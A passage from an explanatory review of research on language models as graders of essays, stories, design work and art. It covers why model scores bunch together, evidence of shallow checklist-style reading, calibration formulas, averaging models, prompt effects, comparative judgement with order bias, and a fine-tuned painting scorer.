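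When the researchers showed the model the pieces in the opposite order, it made the same choice about creative quality 83% of the time, so it wasn't simply guessing. It seems to have had a fairly stable preference that the reviewers did not share. This fits shallow reading, because a grader can often check whether a piece follows an instruction by looking for a particular element. However, only one reviewer judged each pair, and with 30 pairs, some of the difference between 19 and 12 could be chance.

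### Are scores worst where interpretation matters most?

Khan and colleagues' grader matched the instructor most often on visual communication, which fits the idea that it responded to visible features. But it matched on only three more maps for visual communication than for empathy. The teaching assistants also did best on visual communication, so layout may just be easier to score consistently.

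The forum stories provide somewhat better evidence. Of the 11 dimensions that Tutone and colleagues tested, Llama's scores followed readers' scores best on elaboration and not at all on surprise. To judge surprise, a reader has to follow the plot and notice when it breaks an expectation, whereas elaboration is visible in almost any paragraph. But even on elaboration, Llama's scores followed readers' scores only weakly. On the Persian texts, which were too short for much of a plot, models did better on originality than on elaboration.

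Kay and colleagues found a pattern that shallow reading would not predict. ChatGPT's average marks were closer to the human averages for the more reflective parts of the assignment (strategy, credibility and justification) than for content and academic quality. In one condition, GPT-4o's average for content was 16 points above the human average. For justification, every average was within 7.4 points of the human one. This surprised the researchers, who had expected content, structure and citations to be easier for a model to recognise.

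This result is about average marks, though, and a grader can match an average without telling good reflection from bad. ChatGPT also compressed its marks by about the same proportion on every criterion. A general problem with the scale would produce this pattern, whereas shallow reading should compress marks most on the reflective criteria.

### Can models interpret literature and art?

Some studies test interpretation directly, without relying on grades. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models 236 questions about language, logic and literature. Specialists wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and some of them also scored the models' answers.

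One question quotes a speech in which Othello declares his love for Desdemona, then asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption. A model that only connects Othello with jealousy will get the question wrong.

On average, the models got 35% of the available marks on literary analysis and 48% on propositional logic (reasoning with words such as "if", "and" and "not"). The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 72% across all subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded another set of answers to reworded questions. It gave the literary answers 84% for relevance, but only 37% for accuracy and 28% for covering the points in the specialist's ideal answer.

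These averages make current models look worse than they are. They include several small models and two that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, which scored below 3% overall. Some questions also had deliberately confusing wording.

The study also includes an example of apparent presence-checking by a grader. In one question, Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke works because "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model's answer missed this and invented a vinyl record with a track about a gardener. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answer zero, but Qwen3 14B, a small model, gave it full marks for explaining a double meaning, even though Qwen had the ideal answer for comparison.

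Sol was a better grader than Qwen overall. Its ranking of the 17 models correlated at 0.988 with the specialists' ranking, compared with 0.819 for Qwen's. Shallow reading may therefore be a problem mainly for weaker graders. But ranking models by their average scores is easier than scoring one piece of work, because many individual errors cancel out.

Models also seem to describe art better than they interpret it. *CARTBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on Chinese works from the Palace Museum in Beijing. The best, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly in four categories that included identifying the subject and the scene, but it scored 56% when it had to infer a work's period from its style.

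A harder task used ten pairs, each with a genuine work and a close imitation. No model identified the genuine work in more than six pairs, and most got four or five right. Experts who examined the errors found that the models gave too much weight to seals, inscriptions and rich detail, and too little to whether the brushwork was coherent as a whole. Khan and colleagues suspect their grader of much the same error, crediting visible details while missing how they fit together.

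Ten pairs are too few to measure ability precisely, and dating a painting takes historical knowledge that a journey-map grader doesn't need. The models did better when they offered new interpretations of 25 famous works. Three experts accepted 71% to 88% of the interpretations as plausible, depending on the model. Those averaged about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5 on the main criteria, where 3 meant competent. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards, and some are small, such as GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

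*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in art critiques by 15 models, whose understanding weakened as the critiques moved from visual description to cultural interpretation. These tests make it more believable that models read shallowly, but they don't show that shallow reading causes bunched grades.

### Does the models' feedback look like a checklist?

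The comments that models write with their scores are some of the closest evidence for presence-checking. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared teachers' feedback with that of three commercial models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. The feedback differed most on the weakest answers, which teachers had scored from 0 to 2 out of 10.

| Feedback on the weakest answers | Teachers | Models |
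|---|---|---|
| Points out a misconception | 31.5% | 5% to 7% |
| Includes praise | 22.6% | 47% to 57% |
| Suggests an improvement | 3.3% | 60% to 77% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback works like a "coverage checklist", because it lists what an answer includes or omits but rarely identifies what the student has misunderstood. The models gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these correlated at 0.82 to 0.99, so the reasoning score added little information beyond the coverage score.

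The task probably encouraged this. The models had an ideal answer to compare with the student's, and their instructions were to score how well the student covered the key concepts. Their comments were also less than half as long as the teachers', which left less room for a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues sorted the comments with software that looked for words such as "incorrect", so they may have missed misconceptions that a model described in other ways.

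The models' total scores still correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.79 to 0.82. Checking for missing concepts can work quite well when complete answers are usually correct. It should work less well for grading empathy, because a journey map can include every expected element without showing any understanding of the user.

A model's comments may also be a poor guide to how it scores. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took passages from five well-known writers and damaged one feature at a time. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, scored each version out of 10. Its reasoning often included praise for the vocabulary, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average. Making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3 points, and simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8.

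This is evidence that a model's scores don't depend on fancy words alone. But changes to structure and voice also alter surface features, so the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek understood the passages. The model also recognised some of the famous texts, and editing them may have reduced the boost they got from a well-known name. No human readers scored the damaged passages, so we can't tell whether the deductions were reasonable.

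### Do people read more deeply?

People use surface features too, and they often disagree about depth. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven undergraduates to compare 60 pairs of short stories for qualities such as empathy, authenticity and emotional effect. In each pair, one story came from a model built to reason at length and the other from one that wasn't. Any two readers made the same choice only 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

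Model graders scored the same stories. They were chosen because their scores had correlated at 0.646 with human ratings of an earlier set. The graders' average scores favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while readers preferred its stories in 55% of their votes. The graders tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score. But the reasoning models generally wrote shorter sentences, so the graders may have been responding to something else about those models' stories.

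The readers' agreement may have been near random because the two competent stories were too close for them to agree on which was deeper. People had agreed well on the earlier stories, which differed much more in quality, so the near-random agreement doesn't mean that psychological depth is impossible to judge.

A rubric can also favour polished work even when people do all the scoring. In Park and Han's study of Korean essays, the students' essays had the highest average score, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing. The models' essays still scored higher overall, partly because of their spelling and formality.

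People disagree so much about depth that a model's low agreement with one person is weak evidence of shallow reading. But some interpretations are plainly wrong, such as the vinyl record in Rob's joke, and a good grader should reject them even when people disagree about harder cases.

### How could an experiment separate the two explanations?

Neither explanation fits all the evidence, and a grader could have both problems. A better test would change how well a piece of creative work shows understanding while keeping its visible elements the same, then do the reverse.

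Researchers could start with 40 student journey maps and make two new versions of each. One would be a hollow version, which keeps all the expected elements but in a combination that no longer makes sense. They could, for example, swap the emotions and pain points of two maps about different users of the same service. The layout and amount of text would stay about the same, but the feelings would no longer follow from the events.

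A plain version would show the same understanding without the obvious labels. Instead of an angry face labelled "frustrated", the map might show that the passenger let two full buses go by and then phoned work to apologise. A reader could still infer the passenger's feelings, but a search for emotion words would find nothing.

Several design teachers would score the maps without knowing which ones had been edited, and no teacher would see two versions of the same map. Their average scores would be the benchmark and would show whether the edits had worked. The model would score each map in a new conversation. It would then choose between each original and its hollow version twice, with the order reversed the second time.

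Let $H$ be the average number of points lost by the hollow versions and $P$ the average lost by the plain ones. If a model judges the maps as the teachers do but uses a different scale, its score $m$ is related to the teachers' score $h$ by roughly $m = a + b\,h$, where $b$ is below 1 when scores are compressed. Compression then shrinks both losses by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio:

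$$\frac{H_m}{P_m}=\frac{b\,H_h}{b\,P_h}=\frac{H_h}{P_h}.$$

Suppose the teachers deduct 2 points from the hollow maps and 0.5 from the plain ones, a ratio of 4. A model with half the teachers' spread would deduct 1 and 0.25, again a ratio of 4. A checklist grader might deduct 0.1 from the hollow maps and 1 from the plain ones, a ratio of 0.1. The two explanations would then give very different ratios, even if both graders gave most of the original maps a score of 4.

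The ratio would be unreliable if the teachers deducted almost nothing from the plain maps, so the direct choices would be an important check. A model that understands the maps should usually prefer the original to the hollow version, whatever scale it uses. To do significantly better than chance, it would need to choose the original in at least 27 of 40 pairs, or nine of ten.

Researchers could also calibrate the model on a separate set of unedited maps that teachers had scored. If the model's only problem is that it bunches its scores, calibration should bring its deductions for the hollow maps close to the teachers'. But if those deductions are small even relative to the model's narrow range of scores, they would remain smaller than the teachers' after calibration.

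The swapped details would have to come from users with similar problems. Walsh and Ivan's scorer deducted much less from an irrelevant answer when the new question tested the same skill as the old one. If researchers moved a complaint about a late bus onto a map of a hospital visit, even a shallow grader could detect the change of topic. A better test would swap details between a passenger angry about missing a job interview and one anxious about travelling alone at night. Both maps would still describe a stressful bus journey, so the grader could detect the swap only by checking whether the feelings fit the person.

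## What widens the scores and makes them more accurate?

Widening a model's scores takes only arithmetic. Suppose the model's scores have an average of $\bar m$ and a standard deviation of $s_m$, and the human scores have an average of $\bar h$ and a standard deviation of $s_h$. The formula

$$m' = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_m}\,(m-\bar m)$$

turns each score $m$ into a new score $m'$, and the new scores have the same average and spread as the human ones. The order of the pieces doesn't change, so stretching helps only a grader that already ranks work well.

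GPT-4's marks for the ten lighting projects, given without a rubric, are a good candidate. They had a correlation of 0.87 with the instructors' marks but only a third of the spread. GPT-4 gave the weakest project 82, and the instructors gave it 43. The formula turns the 82 into

$$74.8 + \frac{12.4}{4.0}\,(82-91.8) \approx 44.$$

This makes stretching look better than it would be in practice, because the formula uses the instructors' marks for the same ten projects.

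Stretching Llama's scores for surprise in the forum stories would not help. Their rank correlation with readers' scores was 0.01, so stretching would only put larger gaps between stories in a nearly random order. Tutone and colleagues conclude that even a 5 from Llama is no basis for predicting a reader's score.

### How does calibration work?

Calibration uses a set of human-scored work to learn how a model's scores map onto the human scale. Rangel and Davalos tested several versions on their 1,000 school essays. The most successful had four steps:

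1. Pick some essays at random as the calibration set, and use their human scores to find the three best models.
2. For each essay, take the average of those models' scores, $\bar m$, and the natural logarithm of the number of words, $\ell$.
3. Fit the formula $s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \bar m + \beta_2 \ell$ so that $s$ comes as close as possible to the human scores in the calibration set.
4. Choose five cut-points that divide $s$ into six bands, one for each score. The cut-points start where each band holds the same share of essays as the human scores do, and then move one at a time to raise QWK.

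The formula and cut-points then score all the other essays. In one run with 100 calibration essays, the formula was

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar m + 1.39\,\ell,$$

with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. Its $s$ was 3.68, which is above three of the cut-points, so its final score was 4. The human score was 5.

The formula weights length heavily. If all three models gave an essay a 3, its final score would be 2 at 200 words, 3 at 340 words and 5 at 900 words. Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to $s$, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57.

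Rangel and Davalos repeated the process with 40 random splits of the essays. These are the average results on the remaining essays when 100 were used for calibration.

| Method | QWK | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that also got a 5 or 6 | Essays scored 1 by people that also got a 1 | Essays at least two points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
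| Three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

In the second row, calibration spread the scores out but didn't improve the ranking. The calibrated model gave far more high and low scores, including to many essays that didn't deserve them, and large errors tripled. Whole-number scores also make this kind of calibration crude. If a model gives hundreds of essays a 4, a cut-point can turn either all of them into 5s or none of them. An average of three models has values such as 3.33 and 3.67, so there are more places to put the cut-points.

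Adding length improved both the spread and the accuracy. The combined method's QWK of 0.758 is about the same as the 0.745 between human raters, and 25 calibration essays were enough for 0.716. The top of the scale is still uncertain because people gave only ten of the 1,000 essays a 6. A typical set of 100 therefore contains one, and the highest cut-point depends heavily on it.

### Should length count?

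Human raters tend to score longer essays higher, partly out of habit and partly because those essays are better. Rangel and Davalos warn that adding length to a model's scoring copies this habit and can reward wordiness. They advise against using length for decisions with serious consequences and recommend it mainly as a baseline, to show how much a grader adds to what a word count could predict.

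The relationship between length and scores also changes with the assignment. Rangel and Davalos fitted each method on six of the seven essay questions and tested it on the seventh. The three models that used length had an average QWK of 0.74 and reached at least 0.70 on five questions. On essays about car-free cities, which were the longest, their QWK was only 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the uncalibrated model. Calibration without length was less risky but helped less, raising the average QWK over the seven questions from 0.58 to 0.62.

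The case for using length is even weaker in creative work. A short story may be short on purpose, and a poster's word count has little to do with its quality. A design teacher who wanted similar gains would need another measurement that predicts the human scores, and that measurement could introduce its own bias, such as a preference for crowded pages.

### Why doesn't averaging several models help?

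Averaging removes errors that differ from one model to another, but not the compression that the models share. The algebra is simple. If three models' scores rise by $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ points for each extra point from human raters, their average rises by

$$\frac{b_1+b_2+b_3}{3}.$$

For each one-point rise in the human score, the median open-weight model's score rose by about a third of a point. Averaging three such models leaves that rate unchanged, so the best essays lose as many points as they would with one model.

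The average may still rank the essays better. For example, if three models have equal spreads and correlate with each other at 0.8, averaging their scores raises the correlation with human scores by about 7%. But it also narrows the spread by about 7%, so the slope stays the same.

On the school essays, taking the median score of several models did not beat the best single model. The best model had a QWK of 0.604, compared with 0.594 for the median of the three best models and 0.535 for the median of 17. OPRAISE tried four ways of combining its three models on the psychology essays. Weighting each model by its accuracy worked best, but the combined marks were still compressed. Averaging seems more useful as a step before calibration, where three models with cut-points did better than one.

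### Can a better prompt widen the scores?

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Gemini, GPT and Claude each marked 153 of the psychology essays with all 27 versions of the prompt.

The table shows the typical error in marks, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The last column shows the error from giving every essay its university's average mark.

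| University | Best combination of model and prompt | Worst combination | Average mark for every essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 | 10.19 | 7.02 |

With a bad prompt, a model's marks were less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Even the best combinations reduced the squared error by only 17% to 29% compared with that baseline. These figures are optimistic because Corsi and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same essays on which they measured the error, and they had only about 50 essays from each university.

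No single approach worked everywhere. The amount of detail in the rubric mattered most for Gemini, while the method of reaching a mark mattered most for GPT and Claude. Information about the usual marks made a significant difference only for Claude. The best combination used the full rubric at universities A and B but no rubric at C. It included the warning against bunched marks only at A and C.

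OPRAISE reports that even its best prompts left the marks compressed, but this may be partly because of how the team chose them. For each model, the team picked the prompt with the lowest squared error, which favours bunched marks when the ranking is imperfect. A prompt that widened the marks without improving the ranking could therefore have been rejected, so the results don't rule out that some other prompt removed the compression.

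Kay and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT human marks for the bioscience essays. When ChatGPT had only the rubric and the essay, the standard deviation of its marks was on average 2.9 to 3.5 marks below the human one across the criteria. When it also received human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, the gap widened to 4.0 to 4.7 marks. Its average marks for some criteria moved closer to the human averages, but others stayed up to 8.6 marks too high.

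The marks bunched most when ChatGPT had only the rubric and marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In that setup, the shortfall grew to 5.3 marks for GPT-4o and 5.8 for GPT-5.1 Instant, and the overall marks averaged about seven above the human ones. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model was readjusting its standard as it went along. It could also have been copying the pattern of its earlier marks, which stay visible in the chat. The researchers used the same essay order throughout and didn't check whether the marks drifted, so neither explanation has been properly tested. Starting a new chat for each piece is an easy precaution.

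### Do scored examples help more than instructions?

Scored examples helped more with the clock drawings, although GPT-5's scores stayed bunched together. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

With 30 examples, GPT-5's average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The study's best image classifier, which learned from tens of thousands of scored drawings, had an average error of 0.52, so the examples closed almost three-quarters of the gap. They may have worked better here than in the bioscience study because they covered every score equally. Clock drawings also have a fixed target, whereas one excellent story may be a poor guide to another.

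The order of the rubric can also affect scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rubric scoring to a multiple-choice test, because some models favour the first score listed and others the last. When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also changes the results. A teacher could check for this by reversing the order and scoring a few pieces again.

### How do choices become scores?

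In comparative judgement, judges decide which of two pieces of work is better instead of scoring each one on a scale. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, developed the theory in the 1920s. No More Marking, a British company that runs assessments of this kind for schools, explains the appeal with shades of purple in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* Most people are bad at identifying a shade by number, but they can easily tell which of two shades is darker.

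The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece $i$ a hidden score $\theta_i$. As *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) sets out, the probability that piece $i$ beats piece $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Software finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. Two pieces with equal scores would each win half of their comparisons with each other, and a piece one point ahead would win 73%.

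Suppose story A beats story B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, which puts A about 1.1 points above B and B about 1.1 points above C. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A would win nine times out of ten.

Comparing only some of the pairs saves a lot of work, because 48 stories make 1,128 possible pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which counting each piece's wins worked almost as well as the Bradley–Terry model when judges had compared every pair. When they had compared only some pairs, Bradley–Terry was slightly but consistently better, because it accounts for the strength of each piece's opponents.

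Scores from comparative judgement have no fixed zero. Adding ten to all of them changes nothing in the formula, so comparisons alone can't show whether a class is excellent or mediocre. Someone still has to decide where a pass or a top grade begins, for example by including pieces with known grades. Comparative judgement removes the need for the model to interpret a grade such as 4, but it doesn't make the model better at judging quality.

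### Does the order of the pieces matter?

Around the start of 2025, No More Marking tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 48 stories by ten-year-olds. The model repeated 398 comparisons that teachers had already made, listing technical features of both stories before each choice. When the company swapped the order of the two stories, 23% of the choices changed. Claude tended to prefer the second story. Teachers have almost no preference for either position, and picked the piece on the left in 51% of more than 37 million decisions.

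Comparisons seem to be especially unreliable when two stories are close. In a benchmark by @LechMazur (2026), models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. The typical model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs where it had clearly preferred one version. This is an extreme test because the versions were nearly identical, but the best few stories in a class may also be hard to separate.

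*Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that order bias distorts a Bradley–Terry scale unless researchers correct for it. The simplest correction is to ask the model to compare the same two pieces twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the answers. If the model gives whichever piece comes first a 70% chance of being better, each piece averages 50%, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't show which piece is better.

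### How well do models agree with teachers' choices?

No More Marking has since reported much better results from a system that combines choices by teachers and models. In its first trial of 2025, 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 wrote a non-fiction piece. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that the model agreed with 81% of 3,640 choices by teachers. In the previous assessment for that age group, teachers had agreed with each other 87% of the time.

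Larger assessments gave similar figures. No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* reports 82% agreement on redrafted work by 3,851 pupils aged 10 and 11. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports 83% agreement in an autumn 2025 assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14. Half of the disagreements in that assessment involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700.

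How often judges agree depends on how much the pieces differ in quality. Two good judges will agree on nearly every pair if one piece is much better, and on about half if the pieces are equally good. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher and the model agreed on only 62% of 26 pairs of magazine articles from a single class, which the company attributes to the class's narrow range of ability. An agreement rate of 82% from a national sample may therefore be too high to expect in one classroom.

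No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* describes an assessment of pupils aged seven and eight in which almost half of the schools used the model and the rest relied on teachers. Both groups averaged 493 points, but the standard deviation was 39 with the model and 46 without it, a ratio of 0.85. That is milder than the compression in most of the essay studies. However, the schools chose their own method, so their pupils may have differed.

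The company also argues that models are better at choosing between pieces than at scoring them. When a model scored each piece separately, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, whereas teachers' choices usually correlate at above 0.7. The company reports "much higher" correlations since the model began choosing between pieces, but the model also improved over that period, which may explain some of the increase. In 2023, No More Marking's *More GPT marking data* reported a correlation of 0.54 for direct scores from GPT-3, a far weaker model than those available in 2025. A fair test would use the same model to score and to compare the same pieces. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) finds that studies of comparisons often lack such a test.

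All of these results come from No More Marking, the company that sells the service, which also reviewed the disagreements. It attributes every large disagreement to human error, often because untidy handwriting put the teacher off. The model reads a typed transcript instead, but the company's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) says that the software sometimes improves the writing as it transcribes it. In a story, it could also correct a phrase the pupil had made strange on purpose.

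The 2026 update doesn't repeat the test of reversed pairs, but it says that lower prices now allow the company to have each piece judged many times, which helps it find inconsistent and biased choices. Repeated judging, better models and a different mix of work may explain why a method that looked so unreliable in early 2025 later agreed with teachers so often.

### Would the trained artwork grader work in a classroom?

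Training on many pieces that people have scored changes the model itself. This works well on school essays. Rangel and Davalos cite trained models with a QWK of 0.78 to 0.80 on the collection they used.

*Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique* reports the most impressive result for art, a correlation of 0.975 with human scores. Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that can process images, on 800 paintings and tested it on 200 others. They added a component that calculates a score from 1 to 100 directly instead of generating it as text. The model's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 3.95 points.

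The researchers bought 750 children's paintings from a stock-image site instead of collecting them from a class, and added 200 works by professional artists and 50 famous masterpieces, such as the *Mona Lisa*. They put every fifth work from each group into the test set, which therefore had about 150 children's paintings, 40 professional works and 10 masterpieces. A grader can get a high correlation on such a mixture partly by distinguishing the children's paintings from the professional works and masterpieces.

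The size of the errors shows how much this could matter. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5 points, and a correlation of 0.975 means that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 22. For errors of the same size in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of $s_h$, the correlation would be roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{1-\frac{5^2}{s_h^2}}.$$

In a class with a standard deviation of 10, that gives 0.87. If the standard deviation were 6, the figure would be only about 0.55. The grader would be just as accurate in points but much worse at ranking the students.

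The model also received a written description of each painting. Some descriptions came with the images, and the researchers wrote others. Descriptions of the masterpieces drew on art history notes or the artists' comments. One description begins "A child's drawing of a family", so the model could identify the painting's group from the text alone. A teacher would have to write a description of every student's work or have the model grade without one.

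Two experts scored all the paintings and agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.99. The two art teachers who rescored children's works for *KidsArtBench* agreed less, with an average QWK of 0.564. The wide range of paintings probably explains part of the difference, as it does for the model. Because the same two experts scored the training and test works, the result shows that the model learned their standard but doesn't show whether it would match another teacher's.

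The study had no separate validation set, which researchers normally use to decide when to stop training, but the paper refers to "validation metrics" that levelled off after about five passes through the data. If those metrics came from the test works, the final result is slightly too favourable. A convincing test would use several classes' work on one assignment, scored by teachers who had no part in the training.

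### Which remedies have people tried on creative work?

There is much less evidence for creative work than for essays, and the studies of design, stories and art report no results for some remedies.

| Remedy | Results on essays and other school writing | Results on creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration with a formula and cut-points | Large gains with length, small gains without it | None |
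| Scored examples or human marks in the prompt | Modest and inconsistent gains in bioscience | Better agreement on lighting projects and engineering sketches, less bunching on pupils' stories, worse results on children's art |
| Information about the usual marks, or a warning against bunching | Compression remained with the best prompts | None |
| Combining models | No gain over the best model on school essays | None for spread |
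| Comparative judgement | 81% to 83% agreement with teachers in large assessments, 77% in history | Order changed 23% of choices between ten-year-olds' stories |
| Training on human scores | QWK of 0.78 to 0.80 | Better agreement on children's art, and a correlation of 0.975 on the mixed paintings |

Calibration is less practical for small classes. Rangel and Davalos's smallest calibration set had 25 essays, so a design teacher with 30 posters would have to score nearly all of them by hand before using the model. The teacher could calibrate with posters from earlier years if the assignment stayed the same.

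Comparative judgement means less work for the teacher. In the class that wrote magazine articles, the model made nine-tenths of the choices and the teacher made the other 26, so she saw every piece twice in under 20 minutes. The school planned to try the method on dystopian fiction next.
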